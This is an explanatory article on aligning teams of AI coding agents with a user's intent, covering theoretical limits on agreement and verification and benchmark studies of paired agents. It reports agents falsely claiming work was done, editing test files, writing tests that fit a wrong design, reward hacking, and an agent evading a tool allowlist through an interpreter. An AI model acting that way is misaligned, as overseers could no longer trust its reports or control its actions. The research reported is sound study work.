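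In a company, the person who types the request may not have the context behind it. Appleton says that a codebase also doesn't contain the politics of who is in charge. She claims that agents "can never discover this context on their own", which is true of an agent that sees only the code. Ace, the tool she was presenting, includes the team's chat in the agent's prompt, so an agent can use such context once people supply it. She gives examples but no measurements, so it is unclear how often a missing fact of this kind spoils a project.

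### Wishes that change and people who disagree

People also find out what they want by seeing results. The woman may realise only in the supermarket that she wants the list sorted by aisle. No question on the first day could have revealed this, because she did not yet want it. An app that exactly matches what she wanted on Monday can therefore fall short by Friday, so a claim of perfect alignment has to specify a time.

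Appleton describes how, when programming was slower, colleagues discussed drafts while someone wrote the code and could still change course. Now an agent may open a pull request, a proposed set of changes for others to review, minutes after someone reports an issue, so colleagues criticize the work when it is already finished. In her demonstration, the team edits the agent's plan before the agent writes any code. One colleague suggests a dropdown menu and another updates the requirements. This helps when people already know what they want. When they don't, fast building may even be an advantage, because they can find out by trying a rough version that takes a few minutes to build.

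If several people share the app, there may be no single wish to match. Suppose the family has to choose what the app shows first. The woman prefers the recipes, then the shopping list, then a meal calendar. Her sister prefers the list, then the calendar, then the recipes, and their mother prefers the calendar, then the recipes, then the list. Two of the three prefer the recipes to the list, two prefer the list to the calendar, and two prefer the calendar to the recipes, so whatever the agents choose, a majority prefers something else.

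Cycles like this one are a long-standing problem in voting theory. *On the Limits of Support-Preserving Alignment and Bounded Filtering* (2026) cites a 2025 result by Qiu that extends the problem to AI: under realistic constraints on learning, no method of combining preferences satisfies a set of natural fairness and independence conditions together. The agents can avoid the problem by following only the woman, who commissioned the app. They then match her intent but may override her mother's and sister's.

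### How much communication agreement requires

In *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment*, Nayebi (2026) asks how much people and AI agents would have to communicate to agree on a set of objectives, even if they all reasoned perfectly. The analysis uses six quantities.

| Symbol | Meaning | In the recipe app |
|---|---|---|
| M | Number of objectives | Correct totals, privacy and easy typing make three |
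| N | Number of agents, including people | Three coding agents and the woman make four |
| D | Number of states an objective may depend on | Every combination of recipes, units and settings |
| ν | Distance between the agents' initial beliefs | The agents assume grams and she cooks in cups |
| ε | Largest difference that counts as agreement | 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1 |
| δ | Permitted probability of failing to agree | 5 per cent |

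For each objective j, a function fⱼ gives every state a score between 0 and 1. Each agent begins with its own beliefs about which state is the true one, broadcasts messages, and updates its beliefs when it receives others. It then works out what score it expects. After the last round, the group has reached agreement if

Pr( |Eᵢ[fⱼ | Πᵢⱼ] − Eₖ[fⱼ | Πₖⱼ]| ≤ εⱼ ) > 1 − δⱼ

for every pair of agents i and k and every objective j. Here Πᵢⱼ stands for what agent i knows about objective j by then, and Eᵢ for the average score it expects given its beliefs. If the woman expects the totals to score 0.90 and the storage agent expects 0.85, they agree at ε = 0.1 but not at ε = 0.01. Exact agreement is the case in which ε and δ are both zero.

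The most general result is a lower bound. For some objectives and initial beliefs, any method of communicating needs at least

Ω(M N² log(1/ε))

bits, where Ω means "at least a constant times". The bound contains N² because every pair has to agree. Going from three coding agents to thirty, with one person in both cases, raises N² from 16 to 961, so the bound grows sixtyfold. Ten times as many objectives make it ten times larger. Precision costs less, since tightening ε from 0.1 to 0.01 only doubles the logarithm. But the bound grows without limit as ε approaches zero, so no fixed amount of communication is enough for every degree of precision.

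Nayebi proves higher bounds for narrower classes of methods. If communication must not leave the agents' beliefs further apart than they were at the start, the bound becomes Ω(M N² (ν + log(1/ε))). A third bound applies when each bit can shift the evidence only by a limited factor and the agents first construct a common set of initial beliefs:

Ω(M N² [Dν + log(1/ε)])

The number of states D can be very large. Twenty yes-or-no features of a situation give more than a million states, and each further feature doubles the number. The effect of a large D depends on ν. Copies of one model presumably start with similar beliefs, so they may agree with each other much more easily than with the woman.

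Perfect reasoners can still reach agreement after O(M N² D + M³N⁷/(ε²δ²)) messages, where O means "at most a constant times". Agents with limited computing power may need far longer, because they have to estimate one another's expectations from samples and can easily miss a rare state. Nayebi constructs a case in which any such sampling protocol needs a number of samples exponential in D. Another calculation, for two agents with one objective, the same initial beliefs and very lenient tolerances, gives a number of steps with about 19 trillion digits. That figure is an upper bound for one protocol that must make limited agents resemble perfect reasoners, so other protocols may need fewer steps.

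Nayebi concludes that nobody can feasibly encode all human values in an AI system, and that large state spaces make reward hacking (scoring well on a measure without achieving its purpose) inevitable somewhere. Nayebi defends the use of idealised agents by arguing that if agreement is hard for them, it can only be harder for real agents. This holds when both face the same problem. But the lower bounds only show that hard problems exist, and a typical software project may not be one of them, so real agents working on an easier problem may still do better than idealised agents working on a hard one.

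The definition also compares the agents' expectations with each other, not with the truth. The woman and all three agents may wrongly expect a high score for the shopping list. If she never thought of privacy as an objective, full agreement on the other objectives does not protect it.

### Approximate agreement on a short list

Nayebi recommends agreeing on fewer objectives and concentrating on the situations where mistakes do the most harm. Cutting the list from 50 objectives to 5 and relaxing ε from 0.01 to 0.1 makes the general lower bound 20 times smaller. In the upper bound, the shorter list alone makes the term with M³ a thousand times smaller. Part of that reduction comes from allowing each objective to fail more often. To keep the total probability of failure below 5 per cent, each of 50 objectives may fail only 0.1 per cent of the time, whereas each of 5 may fail 1 per cent. The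 result is a guarantee of reliability on five objectives, within a tolerance and with a stated probability of failure.

Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, proposes such a list for corrigibility, the property of staying open to correction and shutdown by people. The agent ranks five objectives. It defers to the human, keeps the off switch working, tells the truth, avoids irreversible effects, and only then pursues its task. In the one-round version, an agent that has learned these objectives imperfectly and plans imperfectly satisfies

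Pr(failure) ≤ C × (planning error + 4 × error in the learned objectives)

where C is smaller when the higher-ranked objectives outweigh the lower ones by wider margins. Failure here means acting without approval, shutting down unasked, lying, or causing an effect that the agent should have avoided. The best policy in this model always proposes an action and waits for approval, which for a coding agent with 200 decisions to make could mean 200 interruptions.

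Corrigibility also doesn't ensure a good recipe app. Nayebi proves that a corrigible agent can still leave the person worse off on average. Ruling this out requires further assumptions, including that the person stops the agent whenever she should expect its action to do more harm than good. The woman could always halt such an agent, but she would first have to notice that it was building the wrong thing.

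### Why no checker works for every program

Somebody who doubts that the agents understood her might want a program that checks their work. Rice's theorem, from 1953, rules out a checker that works on all programs. If a property concerns what a program computes, and some programs have it while others lack it, then no algorithm can correctly decide for every program whether it has that property.

Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024), in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, apply the theorem to AI models. They assume a judge function J(i, o) that returns "true" if output o is acceptable for input i. Suppose there were also a verifier V that could read any model's code and report whether the model is aligned, meaning that all its outputs satisfy the judge. A programmer could then write a model that contains V and runs it on the model's own code. The model gives an unacceptable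 output if V reports that it is aligned, and only acceptable outputs if V reports that it is misaligned. V is wrong either way, so no such verifier can exist. The proof needs only this one model, however, and a verifier that fails on it might still work on every existing recipe app.

The theorem does not cover properties of the code itself. Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, gives the example of whether a machine's description has at most 100 states, which an algorithm can settle by counting. An automatic check on the types of quantities also examines only the code, but whether the shopping list always shows the right total depends on the program's behaviour. Fox (2024), in *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines*, disputes how far the theorem applies even to behaviour, and argues that it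 cannot in general settle whether an algorithm can decide if a machine is "moral" or "contained".

An agent that runs tools raises the same difficulty more concretely. *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (Franco and Gershenson, 2026) describes an agent that runs a harmless program and then, if that program ever finishes, runs a dangerous one. The agent is safe only if the first program never finishes. Predicting whether a program will finish is the halting problem, which no algorithm can solve for all programs. Limiting the agent to a list of approved tools doesn't help if the list includes an interpreter, a tool that runs whatever code it receives, because the agent can pass it the dangerous program as data.

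They also prove that any certification method that never approves an unsafe agent must fail to approve some safe agent. Their example is an agent that keeps applying the method to its own code and will do something dangerous only if the method certifies it. A method that never approves unsafe agents cannot certify this one, so the agent never does anything dangerous. An agent can therefore be safe without being provably safe, and an agent might likewise serve its principal perfectly without anybody being able to show that it does.

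*Robust AI Security and Alignment* (2025) derives a related limit by extending Gödel's incompleteness theorem to the guardrails around AI systems. It defines alignment much more narrowly than as a match with someone's intent, requiring only that the system process acceptable prompts and block undesirable ones.

### Programs built with proofs

The usual reply to Rice's theorem is that developers don't have to judge arbitrary programs, because they can write a particular program together with a proof. Suppose the shopping list program starts the flour total at zero and adds the quantity from each recipe in turn. The total is correct for zero recipes, and if it is correct for n recipes, adding the next quantity makes it correct for n + 1. It is therefore correct for any number of recipes, provided all quantities are whole numbers of grams. Rice's theorem doesn't rule out this proof, which covers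 infinitely many inputs.

Melo and colleagues make the same point about AI models. Designers can build infinitely many models with a desired property if they start from operations proven to have it and combine them only in ways that preserve it. They also propose a filter in which the judge inspects each output and the system returns a safe substitute if the judge disapproves. This guarantees acceptable outputs from any model that always finishes, although the substitutes may be useless. An agent is a model in a loop, and a loop may never end, so they would add a counter that forces it to stop. Once everything is finite, a verifier could in principle try every input, but there are 2⁸⁰⁰⁰ possible inputs of 1,000 characters at 8 bits each.

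Gumbau Mezquita objects that this approach certifies one finite system at one moment. A system that rewrites itself may be different tomorrow, and no algorithm can tell in general whether a certified property will survive the next change. This is a serious objection to a single certificate meant to last forever. But a software project can repeat the checks at each merge and reject any version that fails, so its owners don't need to predict every future version.

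Finite limits also help with tool-using agents. Franco and Gershenson show that if an agent has a bounded context, bounded values and time-limited tools, its run must eventually stop or repeat itself, so simulation can determine whether it ever requests anything on a checkable list of dangerous programs. Removing any one of these limits makes the problem undecidable. Even with all three, the problem is PSPACE-complete, so every known method takes exponential time in the worst case. Franco and Gershenson add that agents proven safe separately may behave unsafely together, so a safety proof for a team must cover the agents' combined behavior.

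All these proofs start from a written specification. Melo and colleagues concede that the main difficulty in practice is defining the judge. A proof that the list adds up the flour correctly doesn't show that the woman already has a full bag at home.

### The arithmetic of many decisions

For the owner of an ordinary project, a success rate is more useful than a result about all possible programs. Suppose a project requires 200 decisions, and the agents get each one right with probability 0.99, independently of the others. They make two mistakes on average and have a 13 per cent chance (0.99²⁰⁰) of making none. At 99.9 per cent accuracy, that chance rises to 82 per cent. To deliver a faultless project 95 per cent of the time, they would need an accuracy of about 99.97 per cent, or one mistake in roughly 3,900 decisions.

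A good check changes these figures more than a somewhat better agent does. If a check catches 95 per cent of mistakes and the agents fix all of those without causing new ones, an error rate of 1 per cent falls to 0.05 per cent. The chance of a faultless project is then 0.9995²⁰⁰, or about 90 per cent.

In this arithmetic, every mistake is equally bad. In practice, many decisions have several acceptable answers, and the woman can ask for a correction after she has tried the app. A project with two small mistakes may therefore still serve her well.

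### When the same mistake occurs twice

The figures also assume that errors are independent, which is doubtful for copies of one model. Correlation between decisions can make faultless projects more common. In the extreme case, a model either understands the whole request or misunderstands all of it. With 99 per cent accuracy on each decision, 99 projects in 100 are faultless and the remaining one is wrong in all 200 places. The average is still two mistakes per project.

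The chance of at least one error cannot exceed the sum of the individual chances, however the errors are correlated. Nayebi uses this rule to divide the permitted failures among the objectives. For 200 unchecked decisions with an error rate of 1 per cent, the sum is 2, which is not a useful limit because a probability cannot exceed 1. With the check, the sum is 200 × 0.0005 = 0.1, so at least 90 per cent of projects are free of errors.

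That guarantee depends on the check catching 95 per cent of mistakes. If the checker is another copy of the model, it may miss the same kinds of mistakes that the working agent tends to make. If half of all mistakes come from tendencies the copies share, and the checker misses all of these but catches 95 per cent of the rest, it catches less than half of the total.

| Accuracy per decision | All 200 right, no check | Check catches 95% of mistakes | Check misses the shared half |
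|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 13% | 90% | 35% |
| 99.9% | 82% | 99% | 90% |
| 99.99% | 98% | 99.9% | 99% |

Voting also becomes less reliable when copies make the same mistakes. In a project with 200 decisions, each between two options, three copies could vote on every decision. If each copy is right 99 per cent of the time and their mistakes are independent, the majority gets all 200 decisions right in 94 per cent of projects. If half of each copy's mistakes are shared by all three, this falls to 36 per cent. The figure of one half is an assumption for this example, and the true share probably varies with the model and the task.

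A check is therefore more useful if it fails for different reasons than the agents do. A type checker applies fixed rules, and a test that runs the merged program doesn't depend on what any agent believed about the other parts. The woman also knows things that none of the copies know. She would notice 200200 grams of flour at once, but she might not notice that the baking powder is missing until Sunday.

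## Experiments with two agents on one codebase

The theorems show which guarantees are impossible, but not how often two real agents build incompatible parts. Researchers have measured this by comparing pairs of agents with a single agent doing the same work.

### One agent against two

Khatua and colleagues made this comparison on 652 tasks. They took 34 starting versions of code from 12 open-source libraries in four programming languages, and wrote a pool of 2 to 12 new features for each version. Each task is a pair of features from one pool. For every pool they also wrote one program containing all the features, which proves that every pair can be combined. The features are small, averaging 52 changed lines in one or two files, but the researchers designed them to overlap. In 77 per cent of the tasks, their own solutions to the two features conflict when merged.

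They tested five models, and every one did worse as a pair.

| Model | One agent writes both features | Two agents write one each | Share of successes lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 48% | 28% | 42% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 47% | 26% | 45% |
| MiniMax-M2 | 36% | 14% | 61% |
| Qwen3-Coder | 22% | 13% | 38% |
| Qwen3-Instruct | 6% | 5% | 27% |

Khatua and colleagues give two figures for how much less often pairs of agents succeed than single agents, and the two seem to disagree. In the body of the paper, they report that GPT-5 pairs and Claude Sonnet 4.5 pairs succeed 25 per cent of the time, around 50 per cent less than a single agent. Their raw counts give success rates of 28 per cent for GPT-5 pairs and 26 per cent for Claude pairs, which are 20 and 21 percentage points below the single-agent rates. "Around 50 per cent" is therefore a relative drop, rounded up from 42 per cent for GPT-5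 and 45 per cent for Claude. The abstract instead gives an average drop of 30 per cent. They do not show how they derived that figure, and the counts do not produce it either as a relative drop or in percentage points. Across all five models together, the success rate for pairs was about 15 percentage points lower than for single agents, a relative drop of 46 per cent.

Programming skill did little to prevent the drop in success, since MiniMax-M2 was the third-best model alone but lost the largest share of its success rate when paired. The gap between solo and paired work was widest on tasks of medium difficulty. Khatua and colleagues suggest that agents have effort to spare for coordination on easy tasks but cannot handle both coding and coordination on harder ones. The gap is also bound to be small where nearly every run succeeds or nearly every run fails. In a small additional trial, success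 fell further with three and four agents.

Each agent in a pair also has less information than the single agent, which reads both feature descriptions and sees all the code. The coordination gap therefore includes any drop in performance caused by this missing information.

### Why messages prevented conflicts but not failures

To find out what the messages contributed, Khatua and colleagues ran the pairs again without them. With an ordinary merge, the GPT-5 pairs' code passed both sets of tests in 20 per cent of tasks with messages and 14 per cent without. Where that merge failed, the researchers tried keeping both agents' lines wherever these clashed, then used a small language model they had trained to resolve trivial conflicts. After those steps, GPT-5 pairs succeeded in 27.9 per cent of tasks with or without messages, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 pairs did slightly worse with messages, at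 26 per cent against 27. The agents had used messages mainly to avoid clashes that the extra merge steps could resolve anyway, and some models spent as much as a fifth of their steps on this.

The content of the messages fits this explanation. When an agent announced a plan in the first turn, 29 per cent of runs had textual conflicts, compared with 51 per cent of other runs. Messages in runs without conflicts also contained more line numbers and file paths. Khatua and colleagues call agreement about who edits which lines spatial coordination. Passing the tests also requires semantic coordination, which is agreement about what the code should do.

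One failed task came from Jinja, a library that generates text from templates. Jinja can group a list of users by city, and one agent had to add an option that controls whether "CA" and "ca" count as different cities. By default they should count as the same. The other agent had to add an option for reversing the order of the groups. Both options belong in the same few lines. The agents exchanged ten messages, totaling more than 3,000 words, mostly about who would edit lines 1161 to 1230. To avoid a conflict, the second agent wrote both options into its own version, and reported that "CA" and "ca" would count as different by default. The first agent had stated the right default earlier, but neither agent noticed the discrepancy, and a one-sentence correction would have prevented the failure.

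The prompt had pushed the agents in this direction. Khatua and colleagues told them to prevent any merge conflict and to coordinate by exact file paths and line ranges, but did not ask them to agree on defaults or behaviour. The researchers developed this wording by fixing earlier failures, and they report that changes to the prompt brought only marginal gains. Even so, agents told to settle what each option does might have had a different conversation.

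### Causes of failure in 50 runs

Khatua and colleagues also read the records of 50 failed runs and assigned each a cause. In 42 per cent, the cause was expectation, meaning that one agent had clearly announced its work and the other acted as though that work did not exist. For example, an agent announced that it would call a function its partner was writing, and the partner said exactly where the code would go. The merge still failed because the first agent wrote its part as if the partner's code would not be there.

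In another 32 per cent, an agent did not do what it had promised. One agent said it would add a check at lines 100 to 104 and later reported the check as done, but the merged code did not contain it. Its partner could not have discovered this, because it had no access to the first agent's copy of the code. The remaining 26 per cent were communication failures. For example, an agent asked its partner which of two approaches it preferred and received no answer, and both continued with assumptions that might not match.

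In the first two groups, nearly three-quarters of the total, the agents had already sent each other the relevant messages, so sending more would probably not have prevented the failures. The ranking of the causes is less certain, because there were 50 runs and the researchers used their own judgement to assign a cause to each. The 95 per cent interval is about 29 to 56 per cent for expectation and 21 to 46 per cent for commitment.

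Khatua and colleagues suspect that training contributes to the problem. Developers train models to distrust claims they cannot check, which protects a model from users who try to mislead it. But an agent whose partner works in a separate copy of the code has to rely on such claims. The researchers did not test this explanation. If it is correct, agents should do better when they can inspect each other's work.

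A later run is consistent with that prediction but cannot confirm it. In May, CooperBench (2026) published results in which a single agent passed 362 of 652 tasks (56 per cent) and two agents sharing a Git repository passed 329 of 645 (51 per cent). The gap was about 5 points, down from about 20 for the best models in January. If the runs are independent, the 95 per cent interval for this gap is roughly minus 1 to 10 points, so the pairs may have done no worse than the single agent. Some of the improvement may come from the shared repository, which changes what the agents can see, rather than from better models. Two agents with a lead, a shared task list and a scratchpad passed 61 per cent, more than the single agent.

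### Two agents working for different people

In the studies above, the agents knew that they had a partner. *Decentralized Multi-Agent Coordination and Communication in Shared Codebases* (Mediratta, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) studies agents that work for separate principals and may not know of each other. Its benchmark, ParallACT, contains 155 pairs of requests for changes to 11 real codebases. One request in each pair comes from SWE-Bench Pro, a collection of programming tasks. The researchers, or the model GPT-5.6 Sol under their supervision, wrote the other to read like an unrelated request that happens to touch the same code.

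In 70 complementary pairs, the two parts have to agree on an interface, as the parts of the recipe app did. In 85 contradictory pairs, both requests require changes to the same code. The label "contradictory" is slightly misleading, because one program can always satisfy both requests, and the researchers wrote and tested such a program for every pair. But they kept a contradictory pair only if their separate solutions to the two requests failed when a tool merged them. The low scores on these pairs therefore measure how agents handle collisions, but not how often collisions occur.

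Mediratta and colleagues ran Claude Opus 4.8 on 50 contradictory and 35 complementary pairs under many conditions. They counted a run as a success if any of three merging methods produced code that passed the joint tests. The last column gives the number of tokens (the units of text a model reads and writes) used, relative to one agent with both requests.

| Condition | Contradictory | Complementary | Cost, contradictory pairs |
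|---|---|---|---|
| One agent with both requests | 62% | 86% | 1.00 |
| One agent delegates the requests to two subagents | 58% | 77% | 1.58 |
| Parallel agents, unaware of each other | 16% | 57% | 1.17 |
| Parallel agents, each told that the other exists | 26% | 60% | 1.14 |
| Parallel agents with free messaging | 20% | 63% | 1.42 |
| Parallel agents with messages at set checkpoints | 22% | 71% | 1.63 |
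| The same checkpoints, with a separate inbox for each agent | 32% | 77% | 2.23 |
| Messaging agents that know each other's request | 56% | 83% | 2.74 |
| One hand-off, from the first agent to the second | 54% | 77% | 1.18 |
| Four alternating turns | 50% | 80% | 1.88 |

On the contradictory pairs, one unaware agent's code passed its own tests in 68 per cent of cases and the other's in 92 per cent. If these outcomes were independent, both would pass in about 63 per cent of cases, almost the same as the single agent's rate. The merged code passed in only 16 per cent. Giving each agent the tests for its own request raised its separate pass rate to 98 per cent, but the merged code still passed in only 38 per cent of cases. Most of the loss therefore came from combining the two agents' code.

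Learning that another agent existed made no statistically reliable difference. Messaging did not reliably help Opus 4.8 either, with one exception: on contradictory pairs, agents with checkpoints and inboxes did significantly better than unaware agents. With this many comparisons, one result that strong could arise by chance. The researchers also tested three open-weight (publicly downloadable) models, each in two agent programs. Across these six combinations, the success rate on contradictory pairs averaged 60 per cent for one agent, 19 per cent for unaware agents and 23 to 28 per cent with messaging. In this larger sample, the small gain from messaging is statistically clear.

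A single hand-off recovered most of the loss and used almost no extra tokens, although the second agent had to wait for the first. The second agent did not need to know the other request, because it could see the code the first agent had written for it. Showing agents the history of earlier edits made them overwrite more of each other's work. The share of hand-offs in which an agent removed at least half of its predecessor's new lines rose from 15 to 30 per cent. Judging by the records, agents often seem to have mistaken the earlier edits for a failed attempt at their own task and replaced them.

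### A function that two agents changed at once

One contradictory pair of requests comes from Ansible, a program for managing many computers at once. Its function `isidentifier` checks whether a piece of text can serve as the name of a variable. The first request asks for the function to reject letters outside the basic English set, as in "křížek", and to treat the words True, False and None as reserved in every version of Python. The second asks for a new option, `allow_dotted`, that lets the function accept a path such as `foo.bar` if each piece between the dots is a valid name.

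A good solution accepts the new option, splits a dotted path into pieces and applies the stricter rules to each piece. In the unaware condition, the first agent rewrote the body of the function with the stricter rules and left out the option, which it had not been told about. The second agent added the option on top of the old rules. Each version passed its own tests, but Git, the tool that tracks and merges versions, reported a conflict, and neither of the other merging methods produced working code.

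When the second agent started from the first agent's finished code, it added the option to the new rules, and both sets of tests passed. The other conditions in which the agents took turns also succeeded, as did the single agent. But every pair that worked in parallel failed, including the pair whose agents knew each other's requests.

In another case, the agents only needed to know about each other. Vuls, a tool that looks for known security weaknesses, needed to recognise a brand of network switch. One agent had to make the program name the hardware, and the other had to choose the matching software from that name. When the second agent did not know about the first, it wrote its own hardware recognition, which conflicted with the first agent's. Once the agents knew about each other, the combined program worked, even though they could not communicate.

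### What went wrong in the conversations

Mediratta and colleagues read every failed Opus 4.8 run in the parallel and single-agent conditions. Of the single agent's failures, 92 per cent were ordinary programming errors, such as logic in the wrong function. In the parallel conditions, 58 per cent of the failures on contradictory pairs involved two versions that each passed their own tests but that no merging method could combine, and almost all of these produced a textual conflict. On complementary pairs, the most common failure, in 53 per cent of failed runs, was a semantic conflict, in which the code merged but the two halves had mismatched names, arguments or forms of data, much like the numbers and text in the recipe app.

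The agents discussed the shared code in 88 per cent of conversations on contradictory pairs and 76 per cent on complementary pairs, and they often reached a concrete agreement. This is an improvement on CooperBench, where messages were vague and ill-timed. However, the agents tended to send messages early and read them late. About a third of messages went unread, and recipients read fewer than a quarter before their first edit.

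Part of this problem lies in the tools. A ParallACT agent has to run a command to collect its messages, whereas CooperBench automatically adds each message to the recipient's next prompt. A designer could easily add automatic delivery to ParallACT, but CooperBench pairs failed even with it.

Agreement did not guarantee success either. On contradictory pairs, 61 per cent of the runs with a concrete agreement still ended in a textual conflict, and only 19 per cent of those passed. Sometimes both agents implemented the agreed design correctly but used different quotation marks or ordered their imports differently, so Git could not combine the files. In other runs, each agent left the merging to the other. Khatua and colleagues had found that agents broke their promises, whereas these agents often tried to keep theirs and failed.

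Such failures partly reflect how the experiment merged the agents' work at the end. The most capable merging method was a very small language model meant for trivial conflicts. A full coding agent that read both versions and ran the tests might have combined many of them. The experiment left out this work, which a careful team would do before finishing a project.

### How much of the loss is missing information

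Pairs of agents that knew both requests did almost as well as the single agent, scoring 56 against 62 per cent on contradictory requests and 83 against 86 per cent on complementary ones. There were too few tasks to establish differences this small. Unaware agents scored 46 percentage points below the single agent on contradictory requests and 29 below on complementary ones, and the informed pairs recovered 40 and 26 of those points. Much of the loss in the parallel conditions may therefore come from missing information rather than an inability to work together. This would be expected from Heng's theorem, since an agent cannot choose code that suits a request it cannot distinguish from many others.

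But the informed condition changed more than the agents' knowledge of the requests. Its prompt also told them that someone would merge their changes, that the merged code had to satisfy both requests, and that they should solve the requests jointly. It gave them a command for waiting up to 90 seconds for a reply. The ordinary messaging prompt said only that another agent was working on "a related requirement". Mediratta and colleagues did not test these additions separately, so the gain may come partly from an explicit common goal.

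The informed agents also divided the work differently, choosing one agent to own the disputed code in 85 per cent of the conversations on contradictory pairs. Textual conflicts fell from about two-thirds of runs to less than a fifth. Runs with an owner succeeded 61 per cent of the time, against 29 per cent without one, though only seven of the 48 runs lacked an owner. In 15 per cent of runs, one agent wrote both features and the other withdrew, so the pair's success there was the work of a single agent.

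Less capable models may need more than knowledge of both requests to match a single agent. On contradictory pairs, the open-weight models averaged 48 per cent when they knew both requests, compared with 19 per cent for unaware agents and 60 per cent for a single agent. On complementary pairs, they nearly matched the single agent, with 71 per cent against 72.

The unaware agents had no plan, so their figures do not measure how well a team keeps to one. The woman with the recipe app would normally give all three agents the same request. In the condition closest to her situation, a single agent received both requests and had two subagents carry them out. With Opus 4.8, this setup scored 58 and 77 per cent, against 62 and 86 when one agent wrote everything, a difference that could be chance. The open-weight models lost 14 and 13 points, and their larger sample was enough to establish the drop.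 The delegating agent could run its subagents one after the other, so this condition is not a pure test of parallel work.

### Failures caused by stale information

Two agents can start with the same facts and still fail because one of them changes the facts while the other is working. Xia, Wu and Park (2026), in *Passes Alone, Fails Together*, give the example of a shop's price list. One agent adds a cache, which stores prices temporarily so the program doesn't have to query the database each time, and changes the existing update function to delete the stored price whenever a price changes. The other agent, working from the old code, adds a function that updates many prices at once, directly in the database. Git merges the two changes without reporting a conflict. When the shop uses the new function to lower a price from 100 to 80, customers who look it up still see the stored price of 100.

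To count such failures, Xia and colleagues run the same tests three times: on the first agent's version, on the second agent's version, and on the merged code. If F stands for the set of failed tests in each case, the number of failures caused by the combination is

Δ = |F(merged) \ (F(first) ∪ F(second))|

A test counts only if it fails on the merged code and passes on both separate versions. All three must be run against identical tests, which the researchers' earlier grading did not ensure. They first ran each separate version only against the tests for its own task, and the merged code against the tests for both. If one version broke the other task on its own, the failure seemed to come from merging the two. Some agents had also edited the test files.

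With both errors corrected, only one of 834 runs still contained a failure caused by combining the changes. The researchers had collected 417 pairs of past changes to Django, a framework for building websites, and had agents write each change afresh without seeing the other. People had, in effect, already made these pairs compatible, so the result does not show that parallel agents rarely clash. Human developers had reviewed and accepted the original changes, and the researchers discarded any pair whose original versions did not merge cleanly or failed the tests.

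Xia and colleagues then designed 36 tasks to cause failures. A script changed a Django function by renaming it, adding a required argument or altering what it returns, while an agent running GPT-5.5 wrote new code that had to use the function. In 105 of 108 runs, the merged code failed tests that each part had passed alone. This result follows almost directly from the design, since code that calls a function will almost always fail if the script renames that function at the same time.

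When the agent received a message describing the finished change, it avoided the failure in 89 of 108 runs, or 82 per cent. In a simpler set of artificial tasks, where the script changed up to four functions at once, a message of about 130 tokens reduced the average number of new test failures from 2.50 to 0.04. The researchers generated these messages from the script, so the messages were complete, correct and available before the agent began to write. A working teammate could usually offer only a plan or a half-finished change, so the 82 per cent is closer to an upper limit on what messages can achieve than to a forecast for real teams.

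A project's owner can't predict the danger from either rate, because pairs of reviewed changes understate it and tasks built around a breaking change overstate it. Xia and colleagues say that measuring the ordinary rate would require records of parallel agents' work from before anyone reviewed or repaired it.

### One requirement across several repositories

Even a single agent can lose track of a requirement that affects several places. *WideSWE* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) collected 120 real tasks, half bug fixes and half new features, that each required changes in at least two repositories. One agent received the request and all the repositories, so the study measures how well an agent working alone carries one requirement through a large system. The agent succeeded only if every repository that needed changes passed all its hidden tests.

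Seven combinations of a model and an agent program solved between 11 and 42.5 per cent of the tasks. The best, GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex CLI, completed at least one repository in 83 per cent of tasks and 64 per cent of all the repositories that needed work. Two repositories that each succeed independently 64 per cent of the time would both succeed about 40 per cent of the time, so the low score for whole tasks is roughly what one would expect, because a task counts as solved only when all its repositories succeed.

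Wang and colleagues examined the best combination's 69 failures. In 26 of them, the agent overlooked a change that one of the repositories needed. For example, one task involved adding the same feature to Sentry's error-reporting tools for Go, Python and Ruby, and the agent changed only the Go version. In two cases, it recognised a necessary change but never made it. In the other 41, it edited every repository, but the result still failed the tests. In just over half of its failures, a different model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, identified the work but did not deliver it, often because it kept investigating and planning.

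The researchers also compared one run across all the repositories with separate runs for each repository on 89 tasks, giving every run the same full request. The joint runs solved 36 tasks and the separate runs 32. The joint runs solved 12 tasks that the separate runs did not, and the separate runs solved 8 that the joint runs did not, so the difference could easily be chance. Separate runs left out less of the required work because each had only one repository to check, but they could not consult related code and needed about three times as many calls to the model. The result is consistent with the ParallACT condition in which both agents knew both requests, and suggests that agents can succeed while working separately if each has the whole request. But the hidden tests belong to individual repositories, so they may miss a mismatch that appears only when the programs run together.

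These scores also depend on the software that runs the model. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 42.5 per cent of the tasks in Codex CLI but 32.5 per cent in Claude Code, the program that Mediratta and colleagues used with Opus 4.8. The scores also go out of date quickly. The CooperBench paper tested models from 2025, and Mediratta and colleagues tested GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, whose developers have since released stronger models.

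One failure in WideSWE would worry a principal even if her agents never disagreed. The task required two of Sentry's programs to exchange information about an error as a structured record with separate fields. The agent instead made one program send only the error's name as plain text, made the other expect plain text, and wrote tests that checked for plain text. The two programs were compatible and all the agent's tests passed, but the code did not do what the request asked.

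## Experiments on team size and structure

Each agent added to a team may need a line of communication to every agent already on it. By Brooks's formula, n agents form n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so there are 6 pairs among 4 agents, 120 among 16 and 4,950 among 100.

### What a hierarchy saves and what it costs

Suppose a project would take one agent 100 hours and can be divided perfectly, and every link between two agents takes an hour of each agent's time. If all n agents talk to each other, each spends 100/n hours building and n − 1 hours communicating. If one agent only plans and the others talk only to it, the number of links falls to n − 1. Each worker spends only one hour communicating, but the planner spends an hour on every worker, and the project takes at least as long as its busiest agent works.

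| Agents | Links, all pairs | Links, one planner | Hours, all pairs | Hours, one planner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 6 | 3 | 28 | 34 |
| 16 | 120 | 15 | 21 | 15 |
| 100 | 4,950 | 99 | 100 | 99 |

If 100 agents all talk to each other, they take as long as one agent working alone. A single planner hardly helps, because the workers need only about two hours each and then wait for the planner. A second level of planners removes most of this bottleneck. If a top planner directs 9 sub-planners with 10 workers each, there are still 99 links, but no agent has more than 11, so the busiest needs about 11 hours. Willison (2026) reports in *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* that Cursor, which makes programming tools, used planners and sub-planners in this way.

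The second level puts more planners between workers. If a worker in one branch changes a data format that a worker in another branch depends on, the news passes through three planners. If each planner passes on a detail 95 per cent of the time, it reaches the other worker 86 per cent of the time.

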